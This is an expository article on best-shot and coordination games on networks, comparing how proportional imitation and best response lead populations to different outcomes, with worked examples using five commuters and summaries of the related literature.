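# Best-Shot and Coordination Games on Networks: How Imitation and Best Response Lead to Different Outcomes

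## The two games and the two ways of revising a choice

A game on a network models people whose choices affect the people around them. Each person, or player, is linked to some of the others, chooses an action and earns a payoff. The payoff is a number that measures how well things turn out for the player, and it depends on the player's own action and the actions of the players they are linked to. Economists use such games to study how people decide whether to get a vaccine, learn a language, try a farming technique or switch to a new computer program.

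The best-shot game and the coordination game are the standard simple models of two opposite ways neighbours can affect a player's choice. In the best-shot game, one person's effort spares others the effort, so a player does best by doing what the neighbours do not. In the coordination game, an action is worth taking only if others take it too, so a player does best by matching the neighbours. Players in both games can revise their choices repeatedly. Where the population ends up depends on whether they copy neighbours who earn higher payoffs or work out which action would give them the highest payoff.

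### Substitutes and complements

A network consists of players and links between pairs of them. Here, the links run both ways and do not change during play. A player's neighbours are the players they are linked to, and a player's degree is their number of neighbours. Jackson and Zenou (2012), in their survey *Games on Networks*, assume that a player's payoff depends only on the player's own action and the actions of their neighbours. Someone two links away can therefore affect that payoff only by changing what a neighbour does.

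Suppose each player either acts (action 1) or does not (action 0). The gain from acting is the payoff from action 1 minus the payoff from action 0, for given actions of the neighbours. If that gain shrinks as more neighbours act, the actions are strategic substitutes. If it grows, they are strategic complements. (The formal definitions also let the gain stay level over part of the range.)

When friends readily lend each other books, their purchases are substitutes, because once one friend has bought a book, the others have little reason to buy a second copy. Software can be a complement, since a researcher gets more out of a program when more of their co-authors use a compatible one.

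The terms "strategic substitutes" and "strategic complements" come from the study of competing firms. In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a working paper published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1985, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983) asked what happens to a firm when a rival competes more aggressively, by charging a lower price or producing more. The firms' products are strategic substitutes if the rival's move lowers the firm's marginal profitability, meaning the extra profit it would earn by being slightly more aggressive itself, and strategic complements if the move raises it.

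So the distinction concerns how neighbours' actions change a player's gain from acting. A reader benefits when a friend buys the book, and a researcher benefits when a co-author installs the program. But the friend's purchase gives the reader less reason to buy, while the co-author's choice gives the researcher more reason to install.

### The payoffs

Let xᵢ stand for the action of player i, either 1 or 0, and let mᵢ stand for the number of i's neighbours who take action 1. In the best-shot game player i's payoff πᵢ is

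πᵢ = H(xᵢ + mᵢ − 1) − c × xᵢ

The cost of contributing is c, a number between 0 and 1. H is a step function that equals 1 if the number in the brackets is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. That number is negative only when neither the player nor any neighbour contributes. The first term therefore gives the player a benefit of 1 if the player or at least one neighbour contributes, and further contributions add nothing.

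This leaves three possible payoffs. A contributor earns 1 − c, a non-contributor with at least one contributing neighbour earns 1, and a non-contributor without one earns 0. The gain from contributing is 1 − c when no neighbour contributes and −c when at least one does, so a player prefers to contribute only when no neighbour does. This makes the actions strategic substitutes.

Boncinelli and Pin (2010), in *Stochastic Stability in the Best Shot Game*, trace the name "best-shot game" to 1983 work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that did not involve networks. With a best-shot good, the largest single contribution determines what everyone enjoys, rather than the sum of all contributions. The network version closely resembles a 2007 model by Bramoullé and Kranton, in which farmers can experiment with a new fertiliser and learn from their neighbours' experiments. The main difference is that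 the farmers choose how much to invest, while players in the best-shot game can only contribute or not.

In the coordination game the payoff is

πᵢ = (alpha × mᵢ − c) × xᵢ

An adopter receives alpha for each adopting neighbour and pays the cost c. Because xᵢ multiplies the whole bracket, a non-adopter earns 0 whatever the neighbours do. The gain from adopting, alpha × mᵢ − c, rises by alpha with every neighbour who adopts, so the actions are strategic complements. Later work took both payoff functions in this form from *Network Games* (Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues, 2006), which assumes that alpha is positive but smaller than c. One adopting neighbour is therefore not enough to cover the cost, so a player with only one neighbour can never profit from adopting.

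Someone who takes action 1 is a contributor in the best-shot game and an adopter in the coordination game. Much of the literature uses "cooperator" for both and "defector" for everybody else.

### Five people and their equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. Checking for one means comparing each player's payoff with what they would get from the other action if everyone else kept theirs. An equilibrium can be bad for the group, and several players might gain by changing their actions together.

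Boncinelli and Pin illustrate the best-shot game with five commuters who live in the same suburb. Ann and Eve are each friends with Bob, Cindy and Dan, and there are no other friendships, so Ann and Eve have degree 3 and the other three have degree 2. Everyone needs to get downtown, and anyone who drives will gladly give a friend a lift. If getting to work is worth 1 and driving costs 0.5, this is a best-shot game with c = 0.5, and the drivers are the contributors.

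For a coordination game on the same links, suppose the five are deciding whether to install a file-sharing program. The time and trouble of installing it reduce a person's payoff by c = 0.5, and each friend who also has it adds alpha = 0.3. Someone who installs it therefore gets −0.5 if no friends have it, −0.2 if one does, 0.1 if two do and 0.4 if three do.

Each game has two equilibria, and the table gives the payoffs that confirm them.

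| State | Players | Payoff now | Payoff after switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot: Ann and Eve contribute | Ann, Eve | 0.5 | 0 |
| | Bob, Cindy, Dan | 1 | 0.5 |
| Best-shot: Bob, Cindy and Dan contribute | Ann, Eve | 1 | 0.5 |
| | Bob, Cindy, Dan | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coordination: everyone adopts | Ann, Eve | 0.4 | 0 |
| | Bob, Cindy, Dan | 0.1 | 0 |
| Coordination: nobody adopts | All five | 0 | −0.5 |

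There are no other equilibria. In the best-shot game, if Ann contributes by driving, Bob, Cindy and Dan do better by riding with her. None of Eve's friends then drives, so Eve has to drive too. If Ann doesn't drive, at least one of her three friends must drive in equilibrium. Eve is also friends with that person, so she doesn't drive. Since neither Ann nor Eve drives, Bob, Cindy and Dan all have to.

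In the coordination game, a player who adopts needs at least two friends who also adopt. If Bob adopts in an equilibrium, Ann and Eve must adopt too, since they are his only friends, and this makes adopting worthwhile for Cindy and Dan. If Ann adopts, at least two of Bob, Cindy and Dan must also adopt, and the same reasoning applies to them. So if anyone adopts in an equilibrium, all five players do.

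The equilibria also differ in total payoff. The total is 4 when Ann and Eve drive and 3.5 when the other three do. In the coordination game, it is 1.1 if everyone adopts and 0 if nobody does.

This network is a convenient but atypical example. It is a complete bipartite graph, which means that each member of the pair is linked to every member of the trio and no links exist within either group. On most networks, coordination games have fewer equilibrium states than anti-coordination games, which include the best-shot game. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* mentions complete bipartite graphs as an exception because they typically have two equilibrium states in both kinds of game.

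### Two ways to revise a choice

In an equilibrium, no one has a reason to change their action. Working out whether people who start out of equilibrium will ever reach one also requires a rule for how they revise their actions from one round to the next.

Under proportional imitation, player i picks one neighbour j at random and compares the payoffs that the two of them earned in the last round. The probability that i copies j's action is

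(πⱼ − πᵢ) / Φ if πⱼ is greater than πᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

Φ is a constant large enough to keep the result between 0 and 1. Cimini (2017), in *Evolutionary network games*, sets it to 1 for the best-shot game and to alpha times the largest degree in the network for the coordination game, which is 0.9 for the five friends. A player who follows this rule needs to know only their own payoff and the action and payoff of one neighbour. They don't need to know what the other neighbours did, the values of c and alpha, or even that their payoff depends on anyone else.

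*Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag, 1996) gives a reason to copy a more successful neighbour only some of the time. It considers people who repeatedly choose among actions with uncertain payoffs, remember nothing from earlier rounds, and see one other person's result. Schlag looked for rules that never lower a person's expected payoff, whatever the odds for each action. The best of these rules is to change only by imitation, never to copy someone who did worse, and to copy someone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

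The simpler rule of copying anyone who did better fails Schlag's test. Suppose a safe action always pays 0.4, while a risky one pays 1 with probability 0.45 and otherwise nothing. The risky action pays more on average (0.45 against 0.4), but it pays less than the safe one 55% of the time, so players who follow this rule drift towards the safe action. Under proportional copying with Φ = 1, a player copies someone who did better with probability equal to the difference in their payoffs. A safe player who meets a risky one then switches with probability 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, and a risky player who meets a safe one switches with probability 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22, so players drift towards the risky action.

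In a large population whose members observe one another at random, this rule approximately produces what biologists call the replicator dynamic, in which an action spreads at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. In Schlag's setting, an action offers the same odds to everyone who takes it, whereas on a network a neighbour's payoff also depends on the neighbour's own neighbours, whom the copier may not share.

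Under best response, a player assumes that the neighbours will repeat their last actions and chooses the action that would then give the higher payoff, keeping the current action if there is a tie. The player needs to know the payoff function and what all the neighbours did, but not what payoffs they received. In the best-shot game, the choice depends only on whether any neighbour contributed, and in the coordination game, on whether the number of adopting neighbours exceeds c/alpha. The rule is short-sighted because the player ignores that the neighbours are revising their actions too.

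The rules can lead the same people to different choices. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cindy have installed the program and Dan and Eve have not.

| Player | Adopting friends | Payoff | Under proportional imitation | Under best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (adopter) | 2 | 0.1 | keeps the program | keeps the program |
| Bob, Cindy (adopters) | 1 | −0.2 | may copy Eve and drop it (probability 0.11) | drop it |
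| Dan (non-adopter) | 1 | 0 | may copy Ann and install it (probability 0.06) | stays out |
| Eve (non-adopter) | 2 | 0 | stays out | installs it |

Dan earned 0 and sees that Ann earned 0.1. He looks at Ann rather than Eve half the time and then copies her with probability 0.1/0.9, so the overall probability that he copies her is about 0.06. If he does copy her and the others don't change their choices, he will earn −0.2, because Ann has two adopting friends and he has only one. Eve would gain 0.1 by installing the program, but none of her friends earned more than she did, so she has nobody to copy.

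Best responders who reach a Nash equilibrium stay there, and they can settle only at an equilibrium. Imitators can leave an equilibrium, and they can also settle at a state that is not one. For example, once everyone takes the same action, players have no other action to copy, so they all keep taking it even if it is nobody's best response.

The number of players who revise at once also matters. In *Dynamics to Equilibrium in Network Games*, Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez (2015) let one player in ten revise in each round. If everybody revised at once, best response could cycle. If none of the five commuters planned to drive one morning, they would all decide to take their cars, and the next day each would count on a friend's car and leave their own at home.

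### The mean-field approximation

Five players with two actions each have 32 possible states, few enough to check by hand, but a thousand players have 2 to the power of 1,000. To get formulas for large populations, researchers use the mean-field approximation, which replaces a player's actual neighbours with average ones. If a share ρ (rho) of the population takes action 1, the calculation assumes that each neighbour takes it with probability ρ, independently of the other neighbours and of who the player is. A player of degree k then has no contributing neighbour with probability (1 − ρ) to the power of k, and an adopter of degree k expects to earn alpha × ρ × k − c. The single number ρ now describes the state of the population, and one equation gives its change over time.

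The calculation ignores which players are neighbours. When Ann and Eve drive, ρ is 0.4. The approximation then gives Bob a probability of 0.36 of having no driver among his two friends, and Ann a probability of about 0.22 of having none among her three. In fact, both of Bob's friends drive and none of Ann's do, and this arrangement makes the state an equilibrium. The approximation can therefore predict how many people contribute better than which ones. Cimini regards it as most appropriate for networks whose players have similar degrees. For networks in which a few players have very many neighbours, a refined version uses a separate average for the players of each degree.

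### The same rule in both games

Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez ran both games under both revision rules on computer-generated networks of a thousand or more players. Best response led to equilibria in both games. Under imitation, the best-shot game always ended with nobody contributing, which is not an equilibrium because any player could then gain 1 − c by contributing. In the coordination game, on networks whose players had similar degrees, imitation ended with either nobody or everybody adopting. Nobody adopting is always an equilibrium, and everybody adopting is one if alpha is larger than c divided by the smallest degree in the network. This condition holds for the five friends, where alpha is 0.3 and c divided by the smallest degree is 0.5/2 = 0.25.

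The paper's abstract says that imitating players do not reach Nash equilibria. Its discussion concludes more narrowly that imitation is a good way to choose in a coordination game and a bad one in an anti-coordination game, which fits the simulations better. An imitating player sees the same things in both games, one neighbour's action and two payoffs, and applies the same formula to them. In the coordination game, copying can bring a population to a state that nobody has a reason to leave, but it never does so in the best-shot game.

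## What the equilibria of each game look like

Best responders can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. On the network of five friends, each game had two equilibria. On larger networks, the best-shot game usually has a great many, and none is better for everybody than another. The coordination game may have few or many, but it always has a smallest one, in which nobody adopts, and a largest one, which is at least as good for every player as any other.

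### Contributors in the best-shot game

A player in the best-shot game gains from contributing only if no neighbour contributes. In equilibrium, therefore, no two contributors are neighbours, and every non-contributor has a contributing neighbour. Graph theorists call such a set of contributors a maximal independent set. It is "independent" because no two members are neighbours, and "maximal" because any player added to it would be a neighbour of an existing member.

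The converse also holds. If the contributors form a maximal independent set, any contributor who stopped would lose 1 − c, and anyone else who started would lose c. The equilibria of the best-shot game are therefore exactly the maximal independent sets of the network, as Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2009) point out in *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets*. As long as c lies between 0 and 1, changing it alters the payoffs but not the equilibria.

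An easy way to find one equilibrium is to make any player a contributor and all their neighbours non-contributors, then repeat this with any unassigned player until everyone is assigned. The result depends on the order in which players are picked. In a star network, each outer player is linked only to the central player. With ten outer players, picking the central player first gives one contributor, while picking an outer player first gives ten.

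The number of contributors varies even when all players have the same degree. Boncinelli and Pin counted all 132 equilibria of a randomly generated network of 20 players with four neighbours each. Every player gets the benefit of 1 in equilibrium, so the total payoff is 20 minus c times the number of contributors. The last column gives this total for c = 0.5.

| Contributors | Equilibria | Total payoff |
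|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 18 |
| 5 | 17 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 81 | 17 |
| 7 | 32 | 16.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 |

The lowest possible number of contributors here is four, since each serves five people (themselves and four neighbours) and there are 20 to serve. With four contributors, everyone is served exactly once. With eight, the 12 non-contributors have 32 links to contributors, when 12 would be enough.

The group as a whole would prefer four contributors to eight, but some individuals would not. The contributors in one equilibrium cannot be a subset of the contributors in another. If they were, any additional contributor in the larger set would have a contributing neighbour and would want to stop. So moving from one equilibrium to another requires at least one person to start contributing, which lowers that person's payoff from 1 to 1 − c.

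### Why listing them is hard

A computer can check all of the roughly one million states of a 20-player network, but checking every state soon becomes impractical as networks grow. Dall'Asta and colleagues cite a 1965 result by Moon and Moser that a network of n players has at most 3^(n/3) maximal independent sets. A network made of separate triangles reaches this limit. Exactly one of the three players in each triangle contributes, so each added triangle triples the number of equilibria. Sixty players in 20 triangles have about 3.5 billion equilibria, and 150 players in 50 triangles have more than 10^23.

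Algorithms can list the equilibria one after another with a manageable wait between them, so the difficulty is how many there are. Finding only the equilibrium with the fewest contributors, or only the one with the most, is also difficult. Both tasks are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for either one that worked on every network could also be used to solve a large class of other problems quickly, and computer scientists generally believe no fast method exists for those problems.

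On random networks, Dall'Asta and colleagues found that simple step-by-step methods quickly reach an equilibrium with roughly the most common number of contributors, while equilibria with unusually few or unusually many are hard to find. They expect self-interested players to have just as much difficulty reaching the equilibrium with the fewest contributors.

### The smallest and largest coordination equilibria

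Ignoring ties, a player does better by adopting only if at least r neighbours adopt, where r is the smallest whole number above c/alpha. For the file-sharing program, r is 2.

Nobody adopting is always an equilibrium, and it is the smallest one. One can find the largest by starting with everyone adopting and removing all players who have fewer than r adopting neighbours. This may leave others with too few, so the process repeats until everyone who remains has at least r. The remaining players form a k-core, where k is the required number of neighbours, here r. Langtry, Taylor and Zhang (2024), in *Network Threshold Games*, credit this use of the procedure to a 2017 paper by Gagnon and Goyal.

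Suppose two more people, Fred and Gina, join the five friends. Fred is friends with Eve and Gina, and Gina is friends only with Fred. Gina has one friend, so she drops out in the first round. Fred started with two adopting friends, but without Gina he has one, so he drops out next. Eve still has Bob, Cindy and Dan, and the procedure stops with the original five adopting.

The final group contains the adopters of every equilibrium. In any equilibrium, each adopter has at least r neighbours who also adopt. The first of these adopters to be removed by the procedure would still have all of those neighbours in the group, which is enough to stay, so the procedure removes none of them. The final group is itself an equilibrium, since its members have enough adopting neighbours and the players who dropped out do not.

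Other equilibria may lie between these extremes. Galeotti and colleagues describe a network of seven people in two separate groups, one of three and one of four, with everyone linked to everyone else in their group. If r is 2, each group can adopt or not regardless of what the other does, so there are four equilibria, in which nobody, the three, the four, or all seven adopt. The two equilibria in which only one group adopts lie between the extremes, but neither contains the other. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering a complete lattice, which means that for any collection of equilibria, there is a smallest equilibrium that contains all of them and a largest one that all of them contain.

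The order also ranks the payoffs. An adopter earns more when more neighbours adopt, and a non-adopter earns 0 regardless, so nobody is worse off in a larger equilibrium. Vives and Vravosinos (2024) give the general rule in *Strategic complementarity in games*: if actions are strategic complements and each player benefits when others take higher actions, the largest equilibrium is best for everyone and the smallest is worst. A population stuck at the smallest equilibrium has therefore failed to coordinate on a larger one that would leave nobody worse off. In the best-shot game, by contrast, moving to an equilibrium with fewer contributors always makes some players worse off.

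A new link also affects the two games differently. In the coordination game, an extra link can only help players reach the threshold r, so the largest equilibrium grows or stays the same. Langtry and colleagues show that only the number of players limits how much it can grow. For example, suppose that r is 2 and people stand in a line of any length, each linked to the person on either side. The two at the ends have only one neighbour each, so they drop out, then the next two do, and so on until nobody is left. Linking the two ends makes a ring, which gives everyone two neighbours, so everyone can adopt.

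In the best-shot game, a new link can make the group worse off. Galeotti and colleagues consider two separate stars with five outer players each. If the two centres contribute, the total payoff is 12 − 2c. With a link between them, the centres can't both contribute in equilibrium. Either one centre and the other star's five outer players contribute, for a total of 12 − 6c, or all ten outer players do, for 12 − 10c.

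### Being different from each neighbour

In *Complementarity and Social Networks*, Bramoullé (2001) studied a family of anti-coordination games on networks. Each player plays a two-person game with each neighbour, must take the same action in all of them, and earns the sum of the payoffs. Bramoullé calls these "complementarity games", although the actions are strategic substitutes. In one example, nonconformists dress either formally or casually and want to look different from the people they know.

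Let F be a person's gain from dressing formally rather than casually next to a casual neighbour, and let C be the gain from dressing casually rather than formally next to a formal one. Dressing formally is better if F times the number of casual neighbours is larger than C times the number of formal ones. When everyone is linked to everyone else, the share of people who dress formally in equilibrium is close to F/(F + C). With 101 people, 50 or 51 dress formally if F and C are equal, and 75 or 76 do if F is three times C. This matches the usual economic intuition that people do more of something when they gain more from it.

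The intuition fails on a star. Each outer player's only neighbour is the centre, so in every equilibrium the outer players all do the opposite of what the centre does. With 101 people, either one or 100 dress formally, whatever the values of F and C.

The star is the simplest bipartite network, a network whose players form two groups with links only between the groups. Trees, square grids and the network of five friends are also bipartite. On these networks, everyone can differ from all their neighbours if one group dresses formally and the other casually. There may be other equilibria too. Bramoullé selects the equilibria with the highest potential, a single number for the whole population that rises whenever any one player makes an improving change. In one standard model, rare mistakes also favour these equilibria.

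The potential in this game starts at zero and falls by C for each link between two formal dressers and by F for each link between two casual ones. If the two sides dress differently, there are no such links, so the potential is at its maximum of zero. This is true for any positive F and C, so the selected equilibria don't depend on the payoffs. If the network is connected, there are exactly two, one for each way of assigning the styles to the sides. Bramoullé also proves that two-sided networks are the only ones on which the selected equilibria never depend on the payoffs.

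Raising an action's payoff can make it less common. Suppose four central players are all linked to one another, and each is also linked to two outer players who have no other links. The outer players always do the opposite of their central neighbour. If F equals C, two central players dress formally in the selected equilibria, as do the four outer players linked to the other two, for a total of six. If F rises to four times C, three central players dress formally but only two outer players do, so the total falls to five.

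The best-shot equilibria are an extreme case in this family. If F is more than n − 1 times C, where n is the number of players, a single casual neighbour makes formal dress the better choice. The casual dressers then form a maximal independent set, as contributors do in the best-shot game. But the payoffs differ, because in the best-shot game a second contributing neighbour adds nothing, so Bramoullé's way of selecting among equilibria does not automatically apply there.

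### Players who know only their own degree

So far the players have known exactly who is linked to whom. This allows very different equilibria on the same network, and a player's degree is a poor guide to their action. In the best-shot game on a star, either the centre or the outer players may contribute. In the coordination game with groups of three and four, the better-connected group may adopt while the other does not, or the reverse.

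Galeotti and colleagues reduce the number of equilibria by giving the players less information. Each player knows their own degree and how likely a neighbour is to have any given degree, but not who the neighbours will be. Someone deciding whether to get a vaccine may know roughly how many people they will meet over the year, but not which ones. Galeotti and colleagues study equilibria in which players of the same degree behave the same way. In the simplest version, a neighbour's degree is unrelated to the player's own degree or to the degrees of the other neighbours.

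In the best-shot game, let q be the probability that a neighbour contributes. A player of degree k has no contributing neighbour with probability (1 − q)^k. This is the same formula as in the mean-field approximation, but here it describes what the players believe. Contributing is worthwhile if this probability is greater than c. The probability falls as k rises, because a player with more neighbours is more likely to have one who contributes, so the players with few neighbours contribute.

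Now let d be the degree of a random neighbour. The threshold t is the smallest whole number for which

(1 − P(d ≤ t))ᵗ ≤ c

The left side is the risk a player of degree t would run by not contributing if everyone of degree t or less contributed. In equilibrium, players with degree below t contribute, those above t do not, and those at exactly t may contribute with some probability between 0 and 1. There is only one such equilibrium, because with a higher threshold neighbours would contribute more often, and players who already preferred not to contribute would have even less reason to contribute.

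In the paper's example, c = 25/64, or about 0.39. If a neighbour is equally likely to have degree 1 or 2, players of degree 1 contribute and those of degree 2 do not, so a random neighbour contributes with probability q = 1/2. The risk that no neighbour contributes is 0.5 for a player of degree 1, which is more than c, but only 0.25 for a player of degree 2. If neighbours are instead equally likely to have degree 2 or 3, players of degree 2 contribute with probability 3/4 and those of degree 3 never do, so q is 3/8. The risk for a player of degree 2 is then (5/8)², which is exactly c. Players of degree 2 contribute more often than in the first case, even though a random neighbour contributes less often.

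In the coordination game, let q be the probability that a neighbour adopts. The mean-field formula alpha × k × q − c then gives the payoff a player expects from adopting. This rises with k, so the players with many neighbours adopt. An equilibrium in which everyone of degree t or more adopts has to satisfy

alpha × (t − 1) × P(d ≥ t) < c ≤ alpha × t × P(d ≥ t)

The right-hand inequality makes adopting worthwhile at degree t, and the left-hand one makes it unprofitable at degree t − 1.

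More than one threshold may satisfy the condition, because adoption by some players encourages others. If alpha = 0.3 and c = 0.5 again, and a neighbour is equally likely to have degree 2 or 4, both t = 2 and t = 4 satisfy it. With t = 2, everyone adopts, and a player of degree 2 expects 0.3 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.1. With t = 4, only the players of degree 4 adopt, and they also expect 0.3 × 4 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.1. Nobody adopting is a third equilibrium. Limited information therefore determines which players adopt first, but several levels of adoption remain possible.

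In both games, better-connected players expect to earn at least as much as the others. In the best-shot game this is because they can rely on their neighbours' contributions, and in the coordination game it is because more of their neighbours adopt. These patterns depend on what players know and on how the network forms. If people were linked only to others of the same degree, players of degree 2 could adopt while those of degree 4 did not. The paper also gives an example of a game with complements in which players know their neighbours' degrees as well as their own. In that example, pairs of people linked only to each other take action 1 while everyone with two neighbours takes action 0, so the less connected players are again more active.

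### One-way links

The best-shot game always has an equilibrium if links run both ways, but many benefits flow in only one direction. Papadimitriou and Peng (2021), in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks*, mention clean air, which helps only the cities downwind, and lifts to work, which a driver can offer to a colleague who lives along the route but may not get in return.

When links run one way, the game may have no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which every player definitely takes one action or the other. Suppose there are three players, and that player 1's contribution benefits player 2, 2's benefits 3 and 3's benefits 1. If player 1 contributes, player 2 has no reason to. Player 3 then gets nothing from player 2 and so contributes, but this gives player 1 a reason to stop. The same argument applies whoever contributes first, and if nobody contributes, all three want to start. *Public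 Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues, 2025) uses this example, which comes from Papadimitriou and Peng, to show how one-way links change the game. A one-way ring with an even number of players does have a pure equilibrium, in which every second player contributes.

In a pure equilibrium with one-way links, no contributor benefits from another contributor, and everyone else benefits from at least one. Such a set of contributors is a kernel, the counterpart of a maximal independent set. Some networks have no kernel, and deciding whether a given network has one is NP-complete, so again no fast general method is likely to exist.

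Deligkas and colleagues add a limit on sharing, as when a subscription allows only a few extra users and the buyer must choose which friends to include. If each contributor can serve only one other player, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is still NP-complete in general, but there is a fast method for networks in which everyone can reach everyone else by following the links. A pure equilibrium always exists under this limit if the links form no one-way loops or the network is two-sided. If each contributor can serve two or more players, the problem is NP-complete even on networks in which everyone can reach everyone else.

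If players can choose at random, an equilibrium always exists. On the ring of three, each player contributes with probability 1 − c. Contributing and not contributing then both give an expected payoff of 1 − c, so no player can gain by changing their own probability of contributing. With c = 0.5, each player contributes half the time and goes without the benefit a quarter of the time.

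## Why imitation ends all contribution in the best-shot game

Every equilibrium of the best-shot game has some contributors. Under proportional imitation, however, contribution dies out on any connected network (one in which a chain of links joins every pair of players) unless everyone contributes at the start.

### Copying goes only one way

When a contributor and a non-contributor are neighbours, the contributor earns 1 − c. The non-contributor earns 1 because it has a contributing neighbour. If the contributor looks at the non-contributor, the difference in payoffs is c, so with Φ = 1 the contributor copies with probability c. The non-contributor never copies the contributor, because the contributor earned less.

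Some non-contributors earn 0 because none of their neighbours contributes. They are the ones who would gain by contributing, but they have no contributor to copy.

The number of contributors can therefore fall but never rise. As long as some players contribute and others don't, at least one contributor has a non-contributing neighbour, because the network is connected. That contributor may stop whenever they revise their action. In a finite population, this continues until nobody contributes.

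If everyone contributes at the start, nobody sees a different action to imitate, so everyone keeps contributing. This is not an equilibrium, since any player with a neighbour could stop, save c and still get the benefit. If a single player stopped for a reason other than imitation, that would set off the decline. If the network has separate parts, the argument applies to each part, and a player with no neighbours keeps their initial action.

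The argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, so it also applies to the simpler rule of copying anyone who did better. Contribution also ends when its cost, c, is small. With c = 0.01, contributors still earn slightly less than the neighbours who rely on them, so they stop one after another.

Once nobody contributes, everyone earns 0, and any player would gain 1 − c by contributing alone. Imitators still don't contribute, because they have no contributor to copy. *Relative best response dynamics in finite and convex network game* uses the term "non-innovative" for this property of imitation. Cimini contrasts the best-shot game with the standard public goods game, in which nobody contributing is an equilibrium because contributing costs a player more than their own contribution returns to them.

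### Leaving an equilibrium

The five commuters show how imitators abandon an equilibrium. Suppose c = 0.5 and they start from the equilibrium in which Ann and Eve drive. When Ann revises, she looks at one of her three friends, each of whom earned 1 while she earned 0.5, and copies that friend with probability 0.5. Suppose she looks at Bob, copies him and leaves her car at home.

Ann now earns 0, because none of her friends drives and she doesn't know Eve, who does. She would earn more by driving again, but she can only copy her three friends, who don't drive and still earn 1 thanks to Eve. When Eve revises her choice, she makes the same comparison Ann did, and sooner or later she copies one of the three. All five then earn 0, and there is no driver left for anyone to copy.

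| Who drives | Ann | Eve | Bob, Cindy and Dan (each) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Eve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Eve | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ann's decision hurts only Ann, while Eve's hurts four people, including Eve. Each sees only one friend's action and two payoffs, so neither can tell how many people her decision hurts.

If each of the five revises with probability 0.1 in a round, Ann and Eve each stop with probability 0.05 per round. On average, both have stopped after about 30 rounds. If Bob, Cindy and Dan are the drivers instead, they all stop too, but it takes about 36 rounds because there are three of them.

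The same reasoning applies to every equilibrium. No two contributors are neighbours in equilibrium, so any neighbour a contributor looks at earned more, and the contributor copies that neighbour with probability c. Outside equilibrium, some contributors have contributing neighbours, and looking at one of those changes nothing. So a contributor in equilibrium is at least as likely to stop as one in any other state. When a contributor in equilibrium stops, their payoff drops from 1 − c to 0, assuming their neighbours keep their actions.

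Schlag found that proportional imitation never lowers a player's expected payoff, but this guarantee fails here because the same action does not give every player the same payoff distribution. Bob gets 1 from staying at home because Ann and Eve drive, but Ann would get 0 because none of her friends drives. If Ann revises her action while the others keep theirs, her expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

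Cimini finds imitation easier to justify as a model of biological evolution, where a payoff stands for reproductive success. A contributor surrounded by non-contributors then dies and a neighbour's offspring takes its place, without any individual having to make a bad choice.

### The speed of the decline

The mean-field approximation shows how quickly contribution disappears. Let ρ be the share of contributors, and suppose that a share q of the players revise in each round. For a player who revises to stop contributing, three things have to happen:

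- The player is a contributor, which has probability ρ.
- The neighbour they look at is a non-contributor, which has probability 1 − ρ.
- The player copies that neighbour, which has probability c.

Since nobody ever starts contributing, the share falls by q × c × ρ × (1 − ρ) per round. Written as a differential equation, this is

dρ/dt = −q c ρ (1 − ρ)

The decline is fastest when half the population contributes. It starts slowly if nearly everyone contributes, because there are few non-contributors to copy, and slows again near the end, when few contributors are left.

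The equation is easier to solve in terms of the odds ρ/(1 − ρ), the number of contributors per non-contributor. Dividing both sides by ρ(1 − ρ) shows that the logarithm of the odds falls at the constant rate qc. If ρ₀ is the share at the start, then

ρ(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/ρ₀ − 1) × e^(qct))

With c = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the product qc is 0.05. If half the players contribute at the start, the odds are 1. After 100 rounds they are e^(−5), or about 0.0067, so about 0.7% of the players still contribute, or 67 people in a population of 10,000. After 200 rounds, the formula gives less than one contributor.

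A higher initial share only delays this. Starting from 99%, the share takes about 92 rounds to fall to a half, and from there the decline is the same as before. Lowering the cost to c = 0.05 makes the whole process take ten times as long.

The formula does not contain the players' degrees. A player with 100 neighbours looks at only one of them, just as a player with two does, and the difference between a contributor's payoff and that of a neighbouring non-contributor is always c. The refined approximation, which keeps a separate average for each degree, confirms this. Let Θ (theta) be the probability that the player at the end of a randomly chosen link contributes. Cimini shows that the share of contributors among players of degree k then falls at the rate

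q c (1 − Θ) ρₖ

and that Θ itself follows the same equation as ρ did. If the initial contributors are a random selection of the population, Θ and ρ start out equal, and both versions give the same curve. If the contributors are mostly people with many neighbours, Θ starts out higher than ρ, because more links lead to them. Players then come across fewer non-contributors to copy, and contribution declines more slowly at first.

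### Simulations on large networks

The approximation treats neighbours' actions as independent. But people stop contributing by copying a neighbour, so non-contributors could cluster, leaving the remaining contributors mostly next to other contributors. Contribution would then decline more slowly than the formula predicts.

Cimini and colleagues tested the formula on two kinds of computer-generated network, each with 10,000 players. In Erdős–Rényi networks, every pair of players is equally likely to be neighbours, so degrees do not differ much. In scale-free networks, most players have few neighbours and a few, the hubs, have very many. The scale-free networks had a minimum degree of 3 and an average degree of about 7.5. They set c to 0.5 and had half of the players, chosen at random, contribute at the start. A tenth of the players revised in each round. The results are averages over 20 runs.

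The share of contributors closely followed the formula down to zero on both kinds of network. Any clustering was too weak to matter. Neither the number of players nor the hubs made a difference.

In some scale-free networks, well-connected players were mostly linked to other well-connected players, and in others they were mostly linked to players with few links. Contribution declined at the same speed in both cases and eventually stopped.

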